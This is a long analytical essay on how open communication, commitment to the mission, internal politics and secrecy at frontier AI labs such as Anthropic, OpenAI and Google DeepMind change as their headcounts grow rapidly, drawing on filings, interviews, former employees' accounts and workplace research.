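# Organisational culture at frontier AI labs: open communication, commitment to the mission and internal politics as the labs grow

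## The labs, their growth and what they claim about their culture

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research lab and now sells to consumers, businesses and governments. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, grew out of a London company founded in 2010. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does its frontier work in a division called Superintelligence Labs. Elon Musk's xAI makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

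People inside these companies decide when a model is safe enough to release and what to tell the public about it, and few outsiders can check their reasoning. Written policies govern some of these decisions, but much still depends on what employees feel able to question and what their colleagues reward. This is why the labs' internal culture has become a topic in its own right.

### The terms

Organisational culture is the shared, mostly unwritten habits and expectations that shape how people in an organisation work together. *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on calv.info, describes the culture one engineer found at the company after joining in May 2024 and staying about a year. The engineer asked about the plan for the next quarter and learned that there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were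 in circulation before the company pushed for a launch. Employees also bring culture from previous employers. So many engineers had come from Meta that parts of OpenAI's infrastructure reminded the engineer of Meta's.

A lab's mission is the public purpose it says it serves, beyond profit. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose has legal force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance it against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. The wording of this duty gives none of the three a fixed weight, so two directors who both take the mission seriously could still vote differently.

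Mission drift is a gradual shift in what an organisation actually pursues, away from its stated purpose. OpenAI is the usual example. The former engineer likened its beginnings to Los Alamos, with a group of scientists at the edge of their field who then happened to build a hugely popular consumer app and later began selling to governments and enterprises. The longest-serving employees were more likely than newer ones to see the company as a research lab or a non-profit. More recently, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) covered a report that the company wants staff to work on short-term revenue instead of a larger user base. Both goals are commercial, but if the mission includes putting AI in as many hands as possible, turning from users to revenue is a step away from it. It would take a series of steps in the same direction to count as drift.

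Internal politics is effort that people spend on winning status, resources or decisions for themselves or their group instead of on the organisation's work. Suppose two teams have each built a coding agent. An open argument about which one works better is ordinary disagreement, however heated, but a manager who withholds test results so that the other team loses its engineers is engaging in politics. Because the distinction depends on motive, politics is hard to measure from outside, and often from inside too.

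### How fast the labs have grown

The early figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet that compared hiring at several AI companies in late 2023. The best source for Anthropic's later growth is its registration filing, whose employee counts appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's most recent number is less well supported, because Tetley (2026) took it from a Financial Times story that relied on two unnamed people. The Google DeepMind counts come from *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025), an organisation chart of the unit.

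| Lab | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes, from the filing |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the filing |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
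| OpenAI | May 2024 | Just over 1,000 | calv.info |
| OpenAI | Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | calv.info |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Tetley |
| Google DeepMind | September 2023 | 2,500 | Woo |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 5,600 | Woo |

Anthropic grew about 62-fold in under four years, and OpenAI twelvefold in three. Even if nobody had left, fewer than one in five of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 could have been there at the end of 2024.

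OpenAI's current size is uncertain. Tetley relayed a report that the company planned to reach about 8,000 staff by the end of 2026, but Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI* (2026), last updated in July, put the number at roughly 4,500. Either hiring had slowed or the chart's figure was out of date. A prospectus would settle the question, but OpenAI is targeting 2027 for its share sale, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

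Counts of Google DeepMind's staff differ by more than a thousand. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* that there were 1,917 people in 2023 and 4,013 in March 2026, well below Woo's figure for six months earlier. The most likely reason is that Revelio Labs counts a company, DeepMind Technologies Ltd., while Woo counts a unit of Google. Both counts show the staff roughly doubling. The unit now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from about twelve in 2023, according to data from the firm Zeki that Fortune (2026) published. The table omits Meta's lab and xAI because each is part of a much larger company and no comparable count covers them separately.

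### Three claims, and what would count against them

Defenders of the labs' cultures make three claims that are harder to sustain with growth on this scale. The claims are difficult to test as slogans, so it helps to spell out what each implies about a lab of 5,000 people compared with one of 100.

Open channels, meaning chat channels that any employee can read, are supposed to let staff see and contest decisions. OpenAI relied so heavily on the chat program Slack that the former engineer received about ten emails in a year, and many Anthropic staff keep open notebooks on Slack. If openness works as its defenders say, an employee outside the team concerned should be able to learn of an important decision before it is final, object where the people deciding will see it, and sometimes change the result. This should hold about as well at 5,000 people as it did at 100.

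Simple arithmetic gives a reason to doubt the claim. Suppose each employee posts ten messages a day in public channels and a colleague can read 400 a day. At a company of 85, the colleague sees almost half of the messages. At 5,300, the figure is under one per cent, even though every channel is as open as before. As a company grows, the claim can hold only if something else directs staff to the decisions that matter, such as good search or a habit of flagging them. Staff may also be unwilling to post bad news, even in a channel open to everyone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and listed cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions. It would count against the claim if staff regularly learned of decisions from the press, or if small closed groups made a growing share of decisions.

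Another idea is that a shared mission keeps politics low, because people who want the same outcome have less cause to fight over credit. If so, politics should stay roughly level as headcount rises, provided that new hires care about the mission as much as earlier ones did, and should rise where that commitment weakens. But growth can hide politics. A company that grows fivefold in two years has new teams to lead and new budgets to hand out, so ambitious people can advance without pushing anyone aside. A period of slower growth would therefore test the idea better.

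High pay also makes it harder to tell who joined for the mission. Anthropic's spending on stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, as EconoTimes reported from the filing. The former OpenAI engineer's account offers a partial check on motives. The engineer thought political skill counted for less there than at other companies, but attributed this to the habit of promoting people for good ideas, not to a shared purpose. The engineer also noticed a change under way as OpenAI filled senior posts from outside. Such hiring has continued, and Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, described several appointments, including a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

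Departures are a poor measure of internal politics. The former engineer estimated that growth alone explained about 70% of exits by OpenAI's leaders, because nearly everyone in leadership had a drastically different job from two or three years before.

The last claim is that a committed founding team prevents mission drift. If so, labs whose founders stay and keep power should hold to their stated purpose better than labs whose founders leave, whatever their size. Whether this holds depends largely on how the founders exert influence. Their personal example and conversation have less effect on staff they are not close to, and while a founder can know 85 colleagues, Anthropic grew by more than 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Voting power does not weaken in this way, and Anthropic's seven founders also have votes through a special share.

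Founders' roles differ enough between the labs to allow a rough comparison. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders are members of the company that holds the special share. At OpenAI, co-founder Greg Brockman took over much of the day-to-day management in 2026 while other senior people left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and safety among those who left. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. If a lab's commitment to its mission depends on its founders, Anthropic should have drifted least from its mission, and Google DeepMind should change more after 2026 than before. But three companies are a very small sample, and they also differ in age and ownership.

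A more basic objection is that committed people may drift too. Kroll and colleagues follow accident researchers in generally assuming that the people running a system act in good faith and judge as well as they can on what they know. Before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers at NASA came to accept departures from the expected standard because earlier ones had ended without disaster, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the "normalisation of deviance". Sincere founders could drift in the same way by making a series of defensible exceptions, and their control would then make the drift harder to correct. The paper argues by analogy from shuttles, aircraft and medical machines and contains no observations from inside a frontier lab, but it does show that commitment alone is not a reliable safeguard.

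### Which evidence deserves the most trust

Court records are the best evidence of how people at a lab behaved. Witnesses testify under oath, and the emails and messages disclosed in a lawsuit were often written before anyone expected outsiders to read them. The 2026 jury trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI made much of this kind of material public. But each side presents the evidence that helps its case, so the records cover a few disputes in detail and leave out ordinary weeks. They also make labs that nobody has sued look better by comparison.

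Securities filings rank next, and for headcounts and voting rights they rank above everything else, because a company that misleads investors in one faces legal liability. However, regulators do not vouch for the contents, and Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy or adequacy. Companies also write filings for prospective investors. In a close and critical reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If that reading is correct, a filing could understate a lab's commitment to its mission as easily as overstate it.

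Outside assessors have access that journalists lack. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and has rules on conflicts of interest. It could eventually become the best source of evidence on a lab's culture, but the assessments focus on the models, and OpenAI agrees the scope, can redact confidential material and can ask for delays in publication.

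Former employees who write under their own names know the daily life of a lab better than any of these sources, and readers can weigh their motives. But confidentiality limits what they can tell, and the former OpenAI engineer began by promising not to reveal trade secrets. The picture also depends on who chooses to speak. That engineer left on good terms, thanked several executives and thought he might return. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Neither is typical of people who leave, and each saw only part of a large company.

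*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It draws on anonymous accounts from three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Anonymous sources can say what named ones dare not, but readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw. Five people who agree are stronger evidence than one, especially if they did not get the story from each other, though they are still only five people out of thousands.

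Executives' own descriptions of their culture deserve the least weight, especially when they are hiring or selling shares. Hours before trading began, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the audience at the Nasdaq that the company differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Amodei may well believe it, but the company was selling about 800 million shares that day. Such statements are most useful when they admit something awkward or make a commitment that others can check later. Official and press accounts can also differ widely, as they did over Google DeepMind's change of leadership. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff of "extraordinary progress". Days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributed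 the same change to the problems in its title.

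## Open channels, staff notebooks and talks by the chief executive

### Why private messages fail as a company grows

Private messages work well in a small company and badly in a large one, in large part because the number of possible pairs of employees grows roughly with the square of headcount. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 people form 780 pairs and 5,000 people form 12,497,500. While Anthropic's headcount rose 62-fold, the number of possible private conversations rose more than 3,900-fold, to about 14 million.

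Nobody needs to talk to 5,299 colleagues, so the total exaggerates the burden on any one person. The harm comes from people missing conversations they would have joined if they had known about them. Suppose an engineer discovers that a safety test gives false results on long documents and tells the two colleagues working on it. In a company of forty, the news probably reaches everyone who runs the test within hours. In a company of 5,000, a team in another building may rely on the faulty test for months, because the team doesn't know about the problem and the engineer doesn't know who else uses the test.

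An engineer who posts in a public channel doesn't have to guess who needs the information. People can follow the channel or search it later, including those who join the company the following year. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, said in an interview Salesforce recorded at its 2025 conference that the company had a couple of hundred employees when Jensen joined, and that relying on Slack as the "source of truth" was the only way it could have reached 1,600 so quickly. Salesforce owns Slack, so the interview was close to an advertisement, and other companies have grown fast using email.

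### One decision in an open channel

How well this openness works depends on what happens to individual decisions. In a hypothetical case, a product team at a lab wants to loosen a safety filter because it blocks harmless chemistry questions.

The team's lead posts the proposal in the project channel, with the number of users affected and a date for the change. If the team has already settled the question in direct messages, the post is only an announcement, and anyone who objects has to ask the team to reverse its decision, which is harder than asking for a different plan.

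Every employee is allowed to read the post, but the people who do are members of the channel, colleagues the lead tags and perhaps someone who searches for the filter that week. The researcher who made the filter strict a year earlier may not be in the channel or search for the filter, and will then miss the post unless the lead thinks to tag them.

If the researcher does see the post, they might reply that testers once got dangerous instructions out of the model by asking a series of innocent-looking questions. Everyone can see the reply, so the lead can't easily ignore it. But this also exposes the researcher, who may be new to the company, unsure of the facts and reluctant to contradict a senior colleague in front of others.

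Somebody then has to decide, and an open channel does not determine who. It could be the lead, the head of the safety team or the chief executive. If nobody knows, the discussion may stop and the change will go ahead by default. Other decisions are never discussed in a channel. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that some critical choice would reach him as a half-page memo with two minutes to answer, and that he would pick an option because he had to eat lunch. The example was hypothetical, but he also said that leaders may have to make thirty other decisions on the same day.

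The thread remains as a record, so if the looser filter later lets something dangerous through, staff can find out whether anyone foresaw it and what answer they got. This works only if someone posts the decision in the channel. If the lead and the researcher settle the matter on a call and nobody writes it up, the thread ends with an unanswered objection, and a later reader may wrongly conclude that the team ignored it.

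### Notebooks at Anthropic

At Anthropic, a good deal of discussion takes place in notebooks, personal Slack channels that colleagues can join. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, compared a notebook to having your own Twitter feed inside the company in an April 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast (Rachitsky, 2026, *Anthropic’s $1B to $19B growth run*). Everyone has a notebook, and people in sales or growth can join researchers' notebooks and read what they are thinking about.

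A notebook belongs to a person rather than a task, so employees can use it to post half-formed worries that don't fit any project channel. Readers also choose whom to follow, which keeps the volume manageable. But this favours people who are already well known. A new employee with a dozen followers can post a warning as openly as Amodei can, but hardly anyone will see it.

One use of notebooks that Avasare described is to challenge leaders. After Amodei said something at an all-hands meeting that an employee disliked, the employee objected in Amodei's notebook to how he had put it, and a long debate followed. Avasare said the company encourages this. The incident is good evidence that at least one person felt able to criticise the chief executive in front of colleagues, but the complaint was about his words, and the incident doesn't show whether such arguments change decisions.

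Avasare, the head of growth, said that managers also see notebooks as a way to spread their beliefs across a fast-growing organisation. He had recently posted about being comfortable forgoing some revenue, and engineers who had just joined the growth team read it and realised that the company worked differently from their previous employers. He thought posts like this helped keep the strategy from drifting as large numbers of people joined. It is reassuring that a head of growth chose that message, but notebooks would have spread a post urging the team to hit its revenue target by any means just as quickly.

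Claude also reads the notebooks. Avasare agreed with his host that the posts supply context for Claude, which staff use throughout their work. Anthropic's HR team has put notices on some onboarding documents asking people to check with a named colleague before editing, because Claude relies on them. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, a guide for customers on working with AI agents in Slack, recommends keeping channels public unless there is a specific reason not to, since a private channel is "a blind spot for every agent that reports on it". (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Companies therefore have a commercial reason for openness that is unrelated to dissent, and a lab could keep its channels open for its agents long after staff had stopped arguing in them.

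Avasare is an executive at a company that was hiring fast, and the episode page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*, carries a notice that the host may be an investor in the companies discussed. Some of his claims are too sweeping to take literally, such as that he had not met a single colleague who had checked out. The story about Amodei's notebook is more credible because it is specific and slightly awkward. He also volunteered a drawback, calling Slack a "maze" in which a person could spend a lot of time getting lost. His account includes no numbers. It would help to know how many employees post at least monthly, how many read notebooks outside their own team and how often a junior person's post gets a reply from someone who can act on it. Anthropic could publish these figures without revealing any messages.

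### Amodei's talks and posts

Amodei told Patel that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the company's culture is good. Anthropic then had about 2,500 employees, and he said it had become hard for him to be directly involved in training models, launching them and building products. He thinks leaders have to explain the company's purpose and the reasons for its actions, and at that size they can't do it person by person.

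Amodei's main tool is a talk to the whole company every two weeks, which staff named the Dario Vision Quest. He tried to resist the name because it made him sound as if he was going off to smoke peyote. He brings a document of three or four pages and talks for an hour about three or four topics, such as the company's models and products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, then answers questions. He said a large fraction of the company attends, in person or online.

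He sees an advantage in speaking to staff directly instead of through a chain of managers "six levels deep". If managers at each level passed on 90% of what they heard, only about 53% of his message would remain after six levels, and the missing part would probably include the doubts and qualifications.

The talks are much less useful for passing information up the company than down. Suppose Amodei answers ten questions at each talk, or 260 a year. In a company of 85 people, everyone could ask about three questions a year, but in a company of 5,300, each person could ask one about every twenty years. Having staff send questions in advance and rank them by vote would make better use of the time, but it would also favour the most common worries, and a serious safety problem may at first worry only a few people.

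Between talks, Amodei writes in his own Slack channel, often in response to questions or to concerns raised in internal surveys. When Patel mentioned reports of long internal memos, Amodei said he wouldn't call them essays, but the difference may be mostly in the name. In Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*, employees describe long posts that invite equally long replies and build up into an archive of the company's debates. The surveys may matter more than the posts. If they are anonymous, an employee can raise a problem without contradicting anyone in public, and the chief executive's written answer still reaches everybody.

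Amodei said he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth, admitting problems and avoiding what he calls "corpo speak". He said leaders can be this unfiltered if they trust the people they have hired. That trust becomes harder to maintain as the company grows, and a frank post can do damage if even one person leaks it.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) likened Amodei's approach to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, who encouraged staff to criticise even senior colleagues. Critics of Dalio's method have warned that it could make employees more guarded. The comparison fits only partly, because Dalio's rule concerned criticism from below, while in the Vision Quest the chief executive does most of the frank speaking. Employees who hear him speak bluntly may still not feel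 safe doing the same.

The 40% figure deserves some caution and is best read as a statement of what Amodei considers important. In a 60-hour working week, a third to 40% comes to between 40 and 48 hours a fortnight, and the talk takes up one of those hours. Preparation, Slack posts, hiring and settling disputes could easily fill the rest, but Amodei gave no breakdown, and "culture" can cover most of what a chief executive does with other people. The estimate is also getting old. Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated it in October 2026, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, with a newer headcount but no newer statement from Amodei.

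### Slack at OpenAI

OpenAI also used Slack, but less formally. Calvin French-Owen, the former engineer who wrote the account on calv.info, found it "incredibly distracting" for anyone who was not organised, but workable for people who curated their channels and notifications. He saw no absentee leaders, and Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and other executives joined in regularly. Visible leadership on Slack is therefore not unique to Anthropic and cannot on its own explain any difference between the two companies' cultures.

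French-Owen also described duplicated work at OpenAI that open communication did not prevent. The team that planned to do a piece of work usually made the decisions about it, without a central committee. He came across about half a dozen separate software libraries for jobs such as managing queues, and his own first project turned out to run parallel to another team's. Some of this duplication should have disappeared if everyone had been reading everyone else's channels. But teams may also have duplicated work knowingly, since OpenAI valued speed and tolerated competing attempts, and building a new version of something can be quicker than adapting a colleague's.

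He described the company as open in some respects and closed in others, with several Slack workspaces that had different permissions. He left in mid-2025, so his account doesn't cover how well the system has worked since.

### Stripe's experiment with open email

The idea of making internal messages readable by default is older than the AI labs. Google ran thousands of internal mailing lists in the 2000s, and the payments company Stripe went further by opening almost all of its email to staff by default. Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, explained the practice in a post for Stripe in 2013, when the company had about 40 employees. An early employee's account, *What it's like to work for Stripe*, says that staff copied every email to a list and that some lists went to the entire company.

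Stripe's reasons were partly practical, since a copied email spares somebody a meeting and leaves a history that new employees can search. But the 2013 post, quoted in *Email is not dead* (2013), also described the experiment as a matter of "both efficiency and philosophy", because Stripe wanted to be a better place to work. *Email is not dead* describes an attempt to copy the system at another company, freistil IT, and admits that too much email still went only to personal mailboxes. People send private messages out of habit, and an open system needs someone to keep correcting them.

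As Stripe grew, it could no longer copy everyone on every email. By the time of the 2013 post, it had sorted its email into more than 100 lists, and people subscribed only to the ones they needed. In late 2014, with 164 employees, Stripe reported that the "vast majority" of its email was still open to everyone inside the company. Buttondown's *How to build a culture of shipping* puts the number of lists at 2.6 per employee, or roughly 430. One of them, Shipped, carried announcements of finished projects, so people could keep up with what the company was making without following any other list.

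Stripe had about as many lists per employee in 2014 as in 2013, so the total had grown roughly in line with headcount. An employee who followed thirty lists in both years would have followed nearly a third of the total in 2013 and about 7% in 2014. Everyone had once seen most things. By 2014 they could still look most things up, which is valuable but requires people to know what to look for.

Stripe also found that it became hard to know everyone's name at around 150 people, and several employees used a company hackathon to build a directory called People. When readers don't recognise the name on a message, they find it harder to judge whether the writer knows the subject, so an open archive becomes less useful unless they can look up who the writers are. At 164 people, Stripe was about one-thirtieth the size of Anthropic in September 2026. Its experience supports the claim that open messages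 can survive fourfold growth, but a lab of several thousand people is well outside the range the two posts covered.

### What researchers have found about visibility at work

Company posts describe how a practice is supposed to work. Researchers have tested parts of it more carefully, with mixed results.

In a 2015 field study, Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, looked at whether people learn from messages that are not addressed to them. One group of employees at a large financial services firm used an internal social network for six months, and a comparable group did not. Users could see who was writing to whom and about what. They became 31% more accurate at identifying which colleagues knew about a subject and 88% more accurate at identifying who knew whom. The other group showed no similar improvement.

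This result probably applies quite well to a lab. A notebook lets colleagues overhear one another in much the same way, and the knowledge is more useful in a company where most people are new. It also goes out of date sooner, because new experts keep arriving and others change jobs. But Leonardi measured whether people knew whom to ask, and an employee who knows who is responsible for a bad decision may still be unable to change it.

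Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School found that workers can be less productive when managers can see them. He studied a huge mobile-phone factory in China, where managers could see across an open floor of production lines. Students he had placed among the workers discovered that the workers knew faster ways of doing their jobs but hid them when managers approached, partly to avoid having to explain why they weren't following the official method. One worker said they wished for a curtain. In an experiment published in 2012, Bernstein had curtains put up around a few randomly chosen lines. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%, and the gain lasted for months. Workers behind a curtain could still see each other, and they used their privacy as a group to try things out and share what worked.

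AI researchers have the same motive for hiding work as phone factory workers, although the jobs have little in common and good ideas can't be counted like handsets. A researcher whose notebook the chief executive may read has a reason to post tidy results and keep the doubtful ones in direct messages. Giving small teams a private place for drafts could therefore improve what they eventually post in public.

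The factory case is a limited guide to safety at a lab. The workers' shortcuts were mostly improvements, and a bad one would have produced a faulty phone. At a lab, quietly departing from the approved procedure could mean skipping a test on a model that helps people make weapons, and open channels are supposed to expose such departures. It is therefore sensible to allow privacy for early ideas, but not for test results or exceptions to a safety rule.

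A study of American central bankers comes closer to the situation of people arguing in a permanent archive. The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Until 1993, its members generally believed that staff erased the recordings of their meetings after writing the minutes. They then learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared what members said before and after they knew about the lasting record. They used software to sort the text of 149 meeting transcripts by topic, and compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build.

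The three economists reported in 2018 that publication made the newcomers prepare better. The newcomers covered more topics and cited more data when they discussed the economy, but they also engaged less with their colleagues in the policy debate and were less willing to depart from the prevailing view. The economists then estimated how much each member influenced what others said later, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of debate.

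The pressure is weaker at a lab in that Slack messages are not published on a schedule, but stronger in that colleagues and managers can read them immediately. Staff also have reason to expect that outsiders may one day see their words, because Musk's suit against OpenAI put so many internal messages before a jury. If lab employees respond as the committee's newcomers did, recent hires will write careful, well-supported posts and hesitate to contradict senior people. This would affect most of the company at Anthropic, where recent hires are the large majority. A lab could check by counting how often people in their first year openly disagree with someone senior and seeing whether the rate has fallen as the company has grown.

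### Attention as the limit

Even if everyone wrote with complete candour, a large company would reach a point where its staff couldn't read everything being written. AI agents have brought that point closer at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company from the inside in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, using employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 long interviews, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. By August 2026, the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour worked by a human, not counting agents that run entirely on their own. Among research staff the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

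Agents write reports, code and questions, and a person has to decide what to do with them. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their own agents produce. That leaves 20 hours of a 40-hour week for meetings, other work and reading the company's notebooks and public channels.

The half-week is an estimate of how long the reading would take, not a record of how people spend their time. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers calculated how long a person would take to read the average amount of text in a session. Nobody needs to read all of it. When an agent searches 300 files for an error, for example, its user can safely skip the pages of notes it produces once the error turns up. Hochstein also points out that the researchers never discuss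 whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. If it isn't, employees could run fewer agents and free some of their attention.

Other findings still suggest that the shortage is real. Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. The share of work spent managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. This work includes building tools to see what the agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Headcount had roughly tripled in that year, which would normally mean more meetings, but employees evidently still needed meetings despite all the writing in open channels.

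The researchers work for Anthropic, the company they studied, and they published while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes how outside academics, in the Guardian, questioned the report's framing and the motives behind it. A company that sells agents benefits when people think agents do an enormous amount of work. The finding about attention is somewhat easier to believe because it is less convenient for Anthropic, implying that customers who buy more agents will soon have more output than they can check.

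The labs' remedy is to have AI do the reading. Jensen told Salesforce that Claude helps staff keep track of "a thousand different channels" by summarising them. In one channel she can ask which of the top customers are having a bad day and get a report in about 30 seconds. Before, she would have had to message people individually. Avasare uses Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to search Slack for signs that teams are working at cross purposes. Both uses depend on open channels, and they may be the best hope of making openness work at 5,000 people. But agents at Anthropic also take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings, which gives staff more to keep up with.

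Summaries also bring back the problem of the chain of managers, because they filter what the writer said before it reaches the reader. This does little harm for a question about customers. But in the case of the chemistry filter, the researcher's objection might be one of two hundred messages in a thread, most of them in favour of the change. A summary that reported general support with some concerns would be accurate, but the person deciding would never learn that testers had extracted dangerous instructions. A lab can check for this failure by going back to decisions that turned out badly and comparing the objections in the original threads with the summaries that leaders read.

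## Secrecy, leaks and closed groups

Thousands of colleagues can read an open channel, and any of them can pass on what they read to a journalist or a rival. Frontier labs have more to lose from leaks than most companies, because competitors and foreign governments want their research methods and reporters are keen to publish what a famous chief executive writes. As a lab grows, it therefore comes under pressure to close the channels meant to keep its decisions visible.

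### How the risk grows with the audience

Suppose each person who reads a post leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. All n readers keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 3% with 300 readers, which was Anthropic's headcount in late 2023. With 5,000 equally discreet readers, it is about 39%. To bring it back to 3%, each of them would have to be about 17 times less likely to leak.

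The same formula describes the benefit of openness. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw, and each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing it and saying so.

| Readers | Chance that at least one leaks the plan | Chance that at least one points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a lab can't simply choose the safer column. It can do better by choosing who reads the plan. If it shows the plan to 50 people who know the subject, each with a 1 in 20 chance of spotting the flaw, someone will point it out about 92% of the time, and the risk of a leak is still 0.5%. A closed group may therefore be a good compromise if its members are chosen for their expertise, but choosing them for seniority or loyalty gives up most of the scrutiny.

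The calculation also assumes that each reader's decision to leak is independent, which is doubtful because a post that angers one employee will probably anger others. Suppose that nobody would leak nine posts in ten, but that each reader leaks the tenth, an inflammatory one, with probability 0.001. The average is still 0.0001. With 5,000 readers, the chance that a randomly chosen post leaks falls from 39% to about 10%, but the inflammatory post is almost certain to leak. A leader who wants to avoid leaks will then learn to be frank only about uncontroversial subjects.

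The size of the audience may also affect p itself, because colleagues can often work out who leaked in a group of twenty, while a leaker among 5,000 readers is much harder to identify.

### Spies, rivals and restricted research

Foreign intelligence agencies, as well as journalists, may want a lab's secrets. Vendrov (2026) worked at Anthropic in a junior role from October 2022, when the company had about forty people, to May 2023. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* describes an all-hands meeting at which an FBI agent told staff that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them.

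Vendrov also describes a phone call with a stranger, a friend of someone he had messaged on Twitter, one night when he couldn't sleep. When Vendrov said he felt unable to end the conversation, the man laughed and said he had trained professionally in getting people to talk to him forever. Vendrov later considered reporting the call to Anthropic's security staff, but decided he had shared only general ideas. The man may have been harmless, but employees can reveal things without meaning to, and they aren't always good judges of how much they have said.

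Compartmentalisation, or limiting information to the employees who need it, is a sensible defence against leaks, because employees can't reveal a training method they don't know. Dario Amodei favoured it long before he ran his own company. While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share research openly, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards", findings that could do harm if they spread. He also made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), which relays a profile from The Information. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

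The same man later wrote long, candid posts for thousands of employees. His openness about strategy and politics was consistent with restricting research, provided that a leak about strategy would do little harm.

Vendrov calls today's Anthropic a "massive organization with many silos and secrets", but says he has very little idea of what is happening there overall, so this is weak evidence about the company now. His memories of the early days are more informative. He had expected to help set the strategy for putting Anthropic's models to beneficial use, and found that the leaders had already made most of the decisions. He says they responded well to criticism, but he could never win the arguments. So even in an office of forty people, where these decisions weren't secret, a new employee could arrive too late to influence them.

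### Restricted workspaces at OpenAI

Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* makes stronger claims about secrecy than the account by Calvin French-Owen that it retells. It describes information as "strictly compartmentalized" in Slack workspaces with "layered permissions", and says employees sometimes learned about new products from the media. On calv.info, French-Owen mentions only "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions" and says that OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. He regularly saw news stories about things the company hadn't yet announced internally, but he doesn't say that these were product launches.

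Even the milder version counts against the claim that open channels let staff see decisions in time to contest them, though how much depends on what the stories were about. Employees lose very little if a reporter describes a new feature the evening before the company planned to tell everyone, but if the story concerns a deal that executives have been negotiating for months, most staff have missed their chance to object.

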